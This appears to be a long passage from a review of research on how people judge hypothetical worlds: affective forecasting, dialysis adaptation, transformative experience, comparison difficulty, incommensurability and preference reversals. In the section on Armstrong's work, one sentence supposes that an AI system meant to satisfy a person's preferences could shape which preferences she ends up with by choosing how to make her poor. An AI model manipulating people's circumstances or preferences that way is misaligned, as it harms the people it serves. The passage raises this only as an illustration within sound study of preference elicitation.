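A question about two hypothetical worlds seems likely to produce the same illusion. The respondent is told which features differ and must hold everything else equal, so she has little reason to think about the rest of life, which would fill most of her time in either world. Schkade and Kahneman add that the illusion is weaker when people focus on something that really is important. Malaria matters far more than winter weather, so the illusion may distort judgements of World A less than it distorted judgements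 of California.

The study compared different people and did not follow anyone who moved, so it can't rule out that some students had chosen a region that suited them. Students who rated the life of a stranger similar to themselves also gave lower ratings on average (1.99) than students who rated their own lives (2.79). But that general pessimism can't explain why they expected Californians to be happier than Midwesterners.

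### What healthy people expect of illness

Healthy people usually rate life with a serious illness lower than patients do. Sackett and Torrance found in 1978 that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. When Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson published a commentary on such gaps in 2003, researchers had established that the gaps existed but not what caused them. Healthy people might be wrong about illness, or patients might be exaggerating how well they felt.

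Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring mood as it happened. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that prompted them at random times of day to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).

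The patients' average was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23. But when the healthy participants read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their own mood would be, their average was −0.38, so they expected to feel bad on balance in a situation where patients felt good. The description doesn't seem to have misled them, because patients who read it gave an estimate of 0.63, close to their estimate for their own typical week.

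The patients also overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never had kidney disease. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16, well above what the healthy group reported. Most of them had presumably been healthy once, so having lived in both situations was not enough to make their comparison accurate. Riis and colleagues suggest that they may have imagined the joy of being cured and assumed it would last.

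Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample might have been unusually cheerful. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average mood was 0.74. A smaller part of the gap may come from healthy people underestimating their own mood. They predicted an average of 0.67 for a typical week but later reported 0.83, and they may be similarly gloomy about others.

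Healthy people's failure to foresee that patients adapt seems to explain the dialysis result better than the focusing illusion does, though it may not explain judgments of every illness. If healthy people exaggerate the harm of an illness because they think only about what it changes, having them rate several aspects of life separately should shrink the gap between their ratings and patients' ratings. *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders* (Baron, Asch and colleagues, 2003) reports a web study that tried this, and if anything the gap grew. The gap also varied in size and direction from one disorder to another.

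None of this shows that healthy people are wrong to prefer health. As Riis and colleagues point out, people also care about achievement, meaning and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A respondent who would hate to depend on a machine can rank dialysis far below health without misjudging how she would feel.

### Whether patients only use the scale differently

Patients' ratings might be high because their standards have dropped. Someone who has been very ill may call a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Patients and healthy people could then report the same average mood while feeling quite different, and asking them many times a day would not reveal the difference.

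Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, argue that researchers should separate real changes in quality of life from changes in how people use the rating scale, which are a measurement error. A person who loses the use of her legs in an accident may come to care less about sport and more about her faith, and she may then rate her life higher because it is better than it was just after the accident. Another person may raise her rating to 70 out of 100 although she feels no better than before.

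Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, used rankings to test whether patients merely use higher numbers than other people when they rate quality of life. If so, patients should rate every situation higher but put the situations in the same order as everyone else. The study recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 25 situations from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The situations included lung disease, diabetes, dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage and paralysis from the neck down.

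Patients with lung disease and patients with diabetes each ranked their own disease higher among the 25 situations than people with neither disease did. A general shift in how patients use the scale can't account for this gap, because the three groups' ratings had the same average and spread across all the situations, and each patient group rated the other group's disease no differently than healthy people did. The evidence was stronger for diabetes than for lung disease, where the difference in ratings, though not in rankings, was only just significant.

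The test does not rule out one version of the objection. A patient might judge her own disease by what is good "for someone in my situation" and judge everything else by the usual standard. Her own disease would then rise in the ranking even if she saw it exactly as healthy people do. Riis and colleagues cite other work that makes this less likely, because the gap persisted on scales that people can't recalibrate.

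Patients did report a lower quality of life than people with neither disease. On the same scale, people with neither disease rated their own lives at 82.7, diabetes patients at 78.5 and lung patients at 73.0. But people with neither disease rated life with these conditions much lower than the patients did, at 63.6 for diabetes and 54.4 for lung disease.

Patients' standards can also drop in a way that no rating scale can correct. A patient who no longer hopes to travel may be delighted by an afternoon in the garden, and if she is, her rating of her happiness is accurate. A healthy respondent can judge her feelings correctly and still disagree with her about whether her life is as good as one with larger ambitions, because that is a question about values.

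### How far the errors extend

People in these studies exaggerate how much their circumstances affect them, but other studies find underestimates or accurate forecasts. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) therefore calls it "too simple" to conclude that people always exaggerate.

People predict fairly well how they will feel on ordinary days. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people in Australia every evening for a week to predict their feelings for the next day on scales from 0 to 100. They then prompted participants nine times a day to report how they felt. Participants overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points. Their average forecast for negative feelings was 29.5, which matched what they remembered in the evening but was higher than the 23.7 they reported during the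 day. The size of the error therefore depends on whether the remembered or the momentary feelings count as the experience.

Moeck and colleagues distinguish this absolute accuracy from relative accuracy, which is whether people feel better than usual when they predict they will. When a participant forecast positive feelings 10 points above her average, her positive feelings the next day were about 2.6 points above it. She predicted the direction correctly but greatly overestimated the size of the change.

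A preference between two worlds requires only relative accuracy. A respondent who overestimates life in both worlds by 20 points will still rank them correctly. She may rank them wrongly if her errors differ enough between the worlds, and the evidence suggests that they can. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review for donors and policymakers, concludes that people underestimate the importance of problems that are hard to imagine and that sufferers do not adapt to. It gives mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. Someone choosing between a world without kidney failure and a world without chronic pain might therefore overrate the first and underrate the second. Good forecasts of ordinary days also don't show that people can forecast life in a remote world, because tomorrow is about as close to experience as a hypothetical situation can be.

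### Experiences that may be impossible to value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her book *Transformative Experience* that some choices pose a more basic problem than inaccurate forecasts. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) sets out her argument. A transformative experience is both epistemically and personally transformative. It is epistemically transformative because it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, such as what it is like to be a parent, and personally transformative because it changes her core preferences.

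On Paul's view, someone making an authentic choice imagines living through each possible outcome, gives it a value according to what it would be like, and picks the option with the highest expected value. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't do this, because she can't imagine being a parent until she is one. Even if she could, having the child might change what she values, so she might value the outcome differently afterwards. She therefore has no value to put into the comparison, which is different from being indifferent between the options.

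She could rely on testimony instead of imagination. The healthy participants in the dialysis study would have made a much better forecast by asking patients how they felt. Even knowing one person with a condition may change how someone judges life with it. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed 43% bad moods and 32% good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good.

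Paul doubts that testimony is enough to judge a life one has not lived. A woman who asks her friends about parenthood doesn't know which of her differences from them will affect how happy she would be as a parent. Paul accepts that she could rely on data about average happiness, which Paul reads as favouring staying childless, but then her choice would not be authentic in Paul's sense. Authenticity matters less to a questioner who only wants an accurate ranking. A more serious limit is that nobody can give testimony about a world no one has lived in, such as one where peach ice cream is the only food.

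People can also choose by their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to experience or what to care about. The woman may want to become someone who loves a child, or to find out what parenthood is like, whether or not it makes her happier. Paul herself accepts that people can choose an experience for what it will reveal to them. Such a preference can be a reason to choose an unknown life over a familiar one, but it is less useful for choosing between two unknown lives that would both be revealing.

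Mathony and Messerli question whether transformative experiences pose a special problem. If these experiences did, people should forecast their happiness less accurately for events such as a serious illness than for events such as a football game. Their meta-analysis found no such difference, as people forecast badly for both. This counts against Paul's explanation but gives little reason to trust anyone's judgement of a remote world. The argument also assumes that happiness ratings measure what Paul calls subjective value. And many forecasting studies compare one group's predictions with another group's experiences, so they can show that predictions are wrong on average but not whether a particular woman could know how parenthood would suit her.

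### Which judgement counts as the preference

If living in a world would change what a person values, it is unclear whose judgement of that world to use. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how an AI system could learn human preferences, illustrates this with a person who is not poor. Three judgements about being poor could come apart:

- What she would prefer if she were poor: she would spend her money rather than save it.
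- What she now thinks she would prefer: she would save.
- What she thinks on a mistaken picture of poverty: she would ask her personal accountant for advice.

Armstrong discards the judgement about the accountant because it rests on a factual error. Her belief that she would save expresses something she wants now, but she would abandon it if she became poor, and might resent being held to it. She doesn't have the preferences she would have if she were poor, and may never have them, which is a reason not to treat them as her true preferences. They may also depend on how she became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each leave her wanting different things. An AI system meant to satisfy her preferences could even influence which ones she ended up with by choosing how to make her poor.

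The dialysis study shows how a questioner might tell a present preference from a mistake. Suppose a healthy respondent ranks life on dialysis very low, and then learns that patients' moods are about as good as her own. If she then ranks it higher, her first ranking was based partly on a false belief. If her ranking doesn't change, she may be expressing what she now values, such as independence. A patient who has stopped minding the machine may still disagree with her, and learning more about patients' moods won't determine which of them is right.

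In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong proposes an automatic penalty for remote situations in which the ideas behind a strong preference no longer go together. His example is a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. People who oppose slavery normally assume that slaves want to be free, but these beings do not, so it is no longer clear what opposition to slavery recommends. Freeing them would seem pointless, but one could still prefer that nobody had created them and that robots without consciousness were used instead.

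Remoteness alone does not trigger the penalty. A future with spaceships and today's morality is remote but raises no such confusion. A person's other preferences can also outweigh the penalty, such as a considered view that some changes to traditional values are acceptable. Armstrong admits that the rule is biased towards the status quo, and that the person whose preferences are in question might not share that bias.

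One commenter challenged that bias by reversing the example. If everyone already lived happily in a world with no concept of liberty, it isn't obvious that they should change to a world like ours. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of actual people, so their present values get a special place. Another commenter thought that the penalty followed from ordinary caution about errors. Suppose a hundred strange worlds are each worth 50, and a person's estimates are off by up to 40 points in either direction. Her highest estimate will probably be close to 90, and she will choose that world over a familiar one that she correctly values at 70. Marking down the worlds she is least sure about would protect her from this mistake.

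Either way, the penalty is a rule for deciding which worlds to bring about, and a questioner should not mistake it for the respondent's own preference. It also helps little when both worlds are ambiguous. Someone comparing a world of willing slaves with a world of animals that want people to eat them could penalise both equally and still not know which is better.

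## Why unlike options are harder to compare

After a respondent has worked out what two worlds contain and what life in them would be like, she still has to weigh one against the other. The more the worlds differ in kind, the more her answer tends to depend on chance, even if the difference in value between them stays the same.

### The same gap, harder to see

In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo avoided the difficulty of measuring differences in value by showing prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asking which in each pair was larger. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes three of the rectangles. Two had the same area but different shapes, and inmates who compared them picked each half of the time. The third was slightly larger than both. Inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle shaped more like it, but only 67% of the time over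 the other.

The larger rectangle had the same advantage in area in both pairs, so the shapes must account for the drop. When two rectangles have nearly the same shape, the extra area is easy to see. When one is taller and the other is wider, the viewer has to judge whether the extra height makes up for the smaller width.

The result conflicts with the simplest theory of variable choices, in which each option has a place on a single scale and the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on their two places. That theory implies strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they must choose X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. For the rectangles, that would mean at least 85% instead of 67%. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) notes that Tversky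 and Russo showed this condition to be logically equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives. Here, independence means that if two options are each compared with the same third option, which of them is chosen more often should not depend on what the third option is.

Choices based on preference show the same pattern. In an example credited to Savage, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates between it and the pony. But when a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. Worlds A, A+ and B have the same structure. If a respondent always chooses A+ over A, and chooses A over B half of the time, strong transitivity would require her to choose A+ over B every time, so the one extra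 clinic in A+ would be enough to decide the choice.

He and Natenzon also report an experiment with 21 Caltech students. The researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each student was about equally likely to choose either, then offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. Students chose it 95% of the time over the safer lottery but 78% over the risky one. Female túngara frogs also show this pattern when they choose mates by their calls. They preferred male B to male A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

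### Dividing the value gap by the dissimilarity

A formula that the psychologist Halff proposed in 1976 allows for these results. He and Natenzon call it the moderate utility model:

P(choose A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

Here u is the value of each option, d is the dissimilarity between them, and F is a rising curve that turns the ratio into a probability, with F(0) = 50%. The dissimilarity must behave like a distance. It is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to B through a third option is never shorter than going directly.

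He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice probabilities fits this formula if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. Suppose people choose X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. Strong transitivity requires them to choose X over Z at least 80% of the time, while moderate transitivity only requires them to do so more than 60% of the time. The choices involving rectangles, lotteries and frogs all meet this weaker condition.

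The simplest curve to use for F is Φ, the cumulative normal curve. Suppose that A is better than B by one point:

| Dissimilarity | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two independent answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(1) = 84% | 73% |
| 2 | Φ(0.5) = 69% | 57% |
| 5 | Φ(0.2) = 58% | 51% |
| 10 | Φ(0.1) = 54% | 50% |

If p is the chance of choosing A, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At a dissimilarity of 10, the respondent picks the worse world 46% of the time, and two of her answers agree about as often as two coin tosses. Her underlying preference is the same in every row. A larger value gap would offset the dissimilarity. With a gap of ten points at a dissimilarity of 10, she would again pick the better world 84% of the time.

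One way to understand the dissimilarity is through a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, the value a respondent sees in each option varies from one occasion to the next, and she chooses whichever option seems better at the time. The dissimilarity is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. Suppose each value has a variance of 50. If the two vary independently, their difference has a variance of 50 + 50 = 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If they have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a variance of 100 − 2 × 0.99 × 50 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If a respondent's view of how much malaria matters changes with her mood, the change could easily reverse her choice between A and B, but it has little effect on her choice between A and A+ because it affects their values almost equally.

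This makes indifference between unlike worlds especially hard to establish. If two worlds are equally valuable, she chooses each half the time, however dissimilar they are. At a dissimilarity of 10, a value gap of one point produces nearly the same split, with the better world chosen 54% of the time. A questioner would need about 630 independent answers before a 54% share was two standard errors from 50%, compared with about nine for an 84% share.

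The signal is even weaker in the small-improvement test. Suppose the respondent is exactly indifferent between A and B, and the clinic in A+ is worth a tenth of a point. At a dissimilarity of 10, adding the clinic raises her chance of choosing the malaria world from 50% to 50.4%, and the questioner would need about 63,000 answers to detect the change. No respondent can give that many, and she would remember her earlier answers anyway. A near-even split could also come from a preferential gap, and the questioner can't distinguish that from indifference using these numbers alone.

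### What makes two options dissimilar

The moderate utility model leaves open how to measure dissimilarity. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure based on the trade-offs that a comparison requires. Their model of a single choice has four steps:

1. The respondent starts with no reason to think that either option is better.
2. By thinking about the options, she gets a noisy signal of which is better. The signal is +1 if the first option is better and −1 if the second is, plus a normally distributed error with variance 1/τ.
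3. She chooses the option that the signal favours. This is the better option with probability Φ(√τ), so τ measures how easy the comparison is.
4. The value of τ rises with the ratio of the value gap to the dissimilarity.

The signal in step 2 shows only which option is better, not by how much. Two options can therefore be easy to compare with a third but hard to compare with each other. A respondent may be certain that A and B are both better than the present world without knowing how to rank them. If she also knew exactly how large each improvement was, she could rank them by comparing the two amounts.

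To calculate the dissimilarity, Shubatt and Yang take the difference in value on each feature, ignore its sign and add up the results. Advantages on opposite sides cancel in the value gap but accumulate in the dissimilarity. Suppose a respondent values the end of malaria at 100 points, the security of the threatened mammals at 80, and a clinic or a single bat species at 1 each:

| Pair | Value gap | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
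|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and a world where one bat species is secure | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 0.98 |
| A+ and B | 101 − 80 = 21 | 101 + 80 = 181 | 0.12 |
| A and B | 100 − 80 = 20 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 0.11 |

The ratio can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every feature and better on some. The respondent then has nothing to trade off, as with A+ and A. A and B are much harder to compare, although the gap between them is twenty times larger. The bat world's ratio with A is close to 1 because its one advantage is so small. Adding a clinic to A barely changes the ratio with B, so a respondent with complete preferences might still hesitate.

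The ratio also depends on how the differences are spread across features. In one of Shubatt and Yang's examples, three features count equally and the options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The first is better by 3 points in total, but the differences add up to 19, so the ratio is 0.16. If the first option scores (3, 14, 9) instead, it is still better by 3 points, but the differences add up to only 5, so the ratio rises to 0.6. The comparison should be easier because the new scores already combine the first option's 7-point lead on the first feature and 8-point deficit on the second into a single 1-point deficit.

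Shubatt and Yang tested the model on choices between phone plans, payments at different dates, and lotteries. The phone plans had two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose on behalf of a customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved, so every question had a right answer. In the new experiments on phone plans and dated payments, each participant made 50 choices, some of them repeated, for a total of more than 66,000 decisions. For lotteries, the researchers used existing data on over a million decisions.

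Participants changed their answers to repeated problems more often when the ratio was low. With phone plans, they did so about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. Results for dated payments were similar. With lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30% as the ratio fell. Participants also took longer over low-ratio problems and felt less sure of their answers. A straight line fitted to the phone plan data gives 32% wrong answers at a ratio of 0 and 6% at a ratio of 1.

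A low ratio often goes with a small value gap, so participants might have been inconsistent only because the options were nearly equal in value. The researchers could check this directly with the phone plans because they knew exactly how much money separated the two plans in each pair. Controlling for that amount did not change the effect of the ratio.

The data support dividing by some measure of dissimilarity more firmly than they support this particular one. Other distance measures fitted the phone plan choices about as well, although they wrongly predicted that some dominated plans would be harder to reject than others. Fees are also easier to combine than the gains in A and B. Shubatt and Yang say trade-offs are hard because people may be unsure how much each feature matters, and may struggle to add up the advantages and disadvantages even when they know. The phone plans mostly tested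 the second difficulty, because the customer's usage fixed how much each fee mattered, whereas someone comparing malaria with mammals faces both.

### Disagreement that looks like difficulty

Many studies pool the answers of different people, and disagreement between them can look like difficulty within each of them. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%, so it is tempting to conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and never wavers would produce the same figures:

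| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Disagreement between people can't explain every pattern of choices. Suppose people choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and X over Z only 60% of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would have to rank X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. Si works out which patterns could come from disagreement alone, from comparison difficulty alone, or only from both together.

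The same framework can test whether comparison difficulty behaves like a distance. The moderate utility model requires that it does. A looser version, weak utility, drops the triangle inequality, so X and Z can be very hard to compare even if each is easy to compare with Y. Under weak utility, one person could produce the 90%, 90%, 60% pattern, which moderate utility rules out.

The triangle inequality holds even though a world with both gains is easy to compare with A and with B, while A and B are hard to compare with each other. With the values above, the combined world is 80 points from A and 100 points from B, and A and B are 180 points apart. The combined world is easy to compare with A and B because the value gaps are large, not because the worlds are close together.

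Si applied the test to the snack choices and to a set of judgements about which images look alike. In both cases, disagreement between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well, and better than comparison difficulty without disagreement. These two datasets therefore give little reason to add comparison difficulty to the explanation, and they can't establish whether it behaves like a distance.

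This criticism does not undermine the main evidence from Shubatt and Yang, because they counted how often the same person gave different answers to the same problem and assigned the problems at random. Differences in taste can't explain the rectangle results either, since one rectangle really was larger, although people might have differed in how shape misled them. The criticism is more serious for surveys about hypothetical worlds. If 54% of respondents choose A, every respondent may be wavering, or 54% may firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

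### Whether the gains share a scale

All of these models assume that each world has a single value for a given respondent, even if noise hides it. Psychologists have questioned such assumptions for decades. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) described how research on choice and on similarity both started from the idea that people convert what they see into a "common currency", and how experiments soon showed the limits of this idea. Walasek and Brown (2023) go further in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, arguing that no universal scale of value exists.

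Walasek and Brown hold that people compare options only with respect to a covering value, Chang's term for whatever makes the comparison meaningful in a given context. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite their work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The first candidate is better if only research matters, and the second is better if only teaching matters. If both matter, Walasek and Brown think there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

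On this view, a respondent can easily choose A when thinking about human health, or B when thinking about wildlife, but one who cares about both has no common scale for comparing them. Walasek and Brown limit their argument to everyday choices, such as those between apartments or cameras, and exclude goods like clean air and human dignity. But if rent and location have no common scale, children's lives and endangered species probably have none either.

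In support, Walasek and Brown point out that people struggle to put consistent prices on things like health and safety. In one set of experiments they cite, the amount people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. Walasek and Brown argue that setting consistent prices should be trivial if people could convert pain and money into the same currency. But noise could also make such prices unstable, so the finding doesn't favour their view by itself.

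### Arrow's theorem inside one person

If covering values have no common scale, knowing that B is much better for wildlife is no more useful than knowing only that it is better. The respondent can decide by one covering value, or count how many favour each option. Either way, she uses only the order of the options under each value.

Walasek and Brown then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining the rankings of different voters into one ranking for society. With three or more options, no method can do all of the following:

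- produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the voters' rankings are
- rank any two options without regard to the others
- rank X above Y if every voter does
- avoid giving a single voter the power to decide everything

Walasek and Brown treat the covering values as the voters and the respondent's overall ranking as society's. In their example, someone is choosing between three apartments, and each feature corresponds to one covering value:

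| Feature | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent. Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who chooses between each pair by counting wins will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, without making any mistake about the apartments.

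A second example has three apartments and seven features. Apartment 1 comes first on three features and the others on two each, so it seems the best. But Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the seven features, so removing Apartment 2 makes Apartment 3 the winner. The fitted rankings that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied are also based on counting wins, so they depend on the other options in a similar way.

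Arrow's theorem shows what follows if people have only rankings to work with, not that they lack a common scale. Walasek and Brown accept that richer information about each covering value could allow other ways of combining the values, and that the paradoxes can disappear if the rankings have a suitable structure. A respondent can also stay consistent by always ranking options by the same covering value. If she always puts human health first, her preferences will never form a cycle, but human health is then what Arrow calls a dictator.

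### What would distinguish the two views

In Shubatt and Yang's model, too, adding or removing options can change a respondent's mind, so such changes distinguish the views less clearly than the apartment example suggests. If A and B are hard to compare, adding a third world that is plainly worse than B gives the respondent some evidence that B is good, so she may choose B more often.

Walasek and Brown also suggest a thought experiment in which participants choosing between two phones learn that battery life should matter most to them. They expect the usual context effects to disappear. A noise theorist could expect the same, because a choice based on battery life alone involves no trade-offs.

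Cyclic choices would be better evidence for distinguishing the moderate utility model from a rule of counting the attributes on which each option is better. Under the model, someone who usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z must also usually choose X over Z. A person who counts attributes can violate this requirement every time she is asked. The evidence would have to come from individuals, because pooled data from three equal groups with different fixed rankings can show a cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

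The size of an advantage may also affect the choice, depending on how the respondent compares the worlds. Suppose B is better than A for wildlife, and the questioner doubles the number of species B protects. On the noise account, this makes B more valuable, so the respondent should choose it more often. If she considers only how the worlds rank under each covering value, the change should make no difference.

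### How a defender of a common scale can reply

The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that trade-offs are a problem in practice but not in principle. In an example that Walasek and Brown discuss, a pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which Baron takes to show that she can weigh the two considerations against each other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could reach the same decision without any trade-off. A rule that put her own survival first would lead her to accept the treatment.

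Varying the numbers would help separate these explanations. If the woman refuses the treatment once the risk of miscarriage is high enough, she isn't simply putting her survival first, though she might be applying a fixed limit on that risk. If she also accepts a higher risk of miscarriage when the infection is more dangerous, she appears to be weighing the two risks against each other.

Other defenders appeal to neuroscience. Activity in some brain regions reflects the value of money, tastes, smells and attractive faces alike, and in one study it tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for seeing attractive faces. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule, choosing by whichever feature varies most between the options, can mimic the predictions of a utility model. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected that this rule fails for goods of different kinds, because finding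 the feature that varies most already requires comparing the features. This objection does not apply to counting wins.

Defenders can also point to the phone plan experiment. Every plan had a definite cost in money, so there was a common scale, but participants still contradicted themselves when the trade-offs were large. Inconsistency therefore isn't enough to show that a scale is missing. However, the researchers supplied the scale by telling participants to minimise cost, and nobody has supplied one for comparing malaria with mammals.

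## How the form of the question changes the answer

Random errors tend to cancel out when enough people answer a question. The form of the question can cause another kind of error, which pushes most answers in the same direction, and asking more people doesn't remove it. Even the order of the options can matter, as it does for language models. A questioner who wants to know how someone ranks World A, where malaria is gone, against World B, where the threatened mammals are secure, has at least four ways to ask:

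- Choosing: the respondent says which world she would rather have.
- Pricing: she says how much she would pay to bring about each world.
- Matching: the questioner leaves a number blank, such as how many species are secure in B, and she fills in the number that would make the two worlds equally good.
- Rating: she gives each world a score, perhaps from 0 to 100.

If she has a single ranking and reports it accurately each time, the four methods will agree. In experiments they often disagree, and in predictable ways.

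### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In the best-known example, people rank bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately.

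Many participants chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. The opposite reversal was much less common:

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real payouts | 32.1% | 4.8% |

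In the experiment with real payouts, each participant named the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and a roulette wheel then determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he received the offer. Otherwise he played the bet. This gave him a reason to name his true price. If a bet was worth 400 points to him but he asked for 550, he would turn down an offer of 500 and be left with the bet.

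Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could explain the results. They supposed that a participant truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. To fit the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it cannot exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, which comes closest, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common whatever the error rates.

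Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the risky bet higher and 3.06 if they didn't. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times he was asked, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550.

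Their explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a risky bet with a large prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment supports this account, because the relative size of the two prizes affected which bet participants priced higher but not which they chose. The difference between the possible losses affected only their choices.

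A participant who reverses could lose money. An experimenter could sell the student above the risky bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then be down 150 points and own neither bet, so the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

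In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott reported experiments they had designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. Among participants who chose the safe bet, 70% of those playing for money then priced the risky bet higher, compared with 56% of those playing for nothing. Participants playing for money also chose the safe bet less often (36% of the time instead of 48%), so these reversals were about equally common as a share of all pairs, at 25% with money and 27% without. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

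### Matching and choice

Matching is the usual way to obtain a judgement of indifference, because the respondent sets a value that makes the two options equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) tested whether people still treat matched options as equal when they have to choose. In one problem, a company needed a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most participants who chose between them picked A.

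Other participants saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers usually implied that B was better. For example, a participant who says A would need a human relations score of 82 to match B must think A is worse than B with a score of 76.

A problem about road safety is closer to a comparison of worlds. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. The first saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. About two thirds of those who chose between the programmes picked the first, so they seemed to value a life at more than that. In the matching version, people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. A government that wanted to follow public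 opinion would fund a different programme depending on which question it asked.

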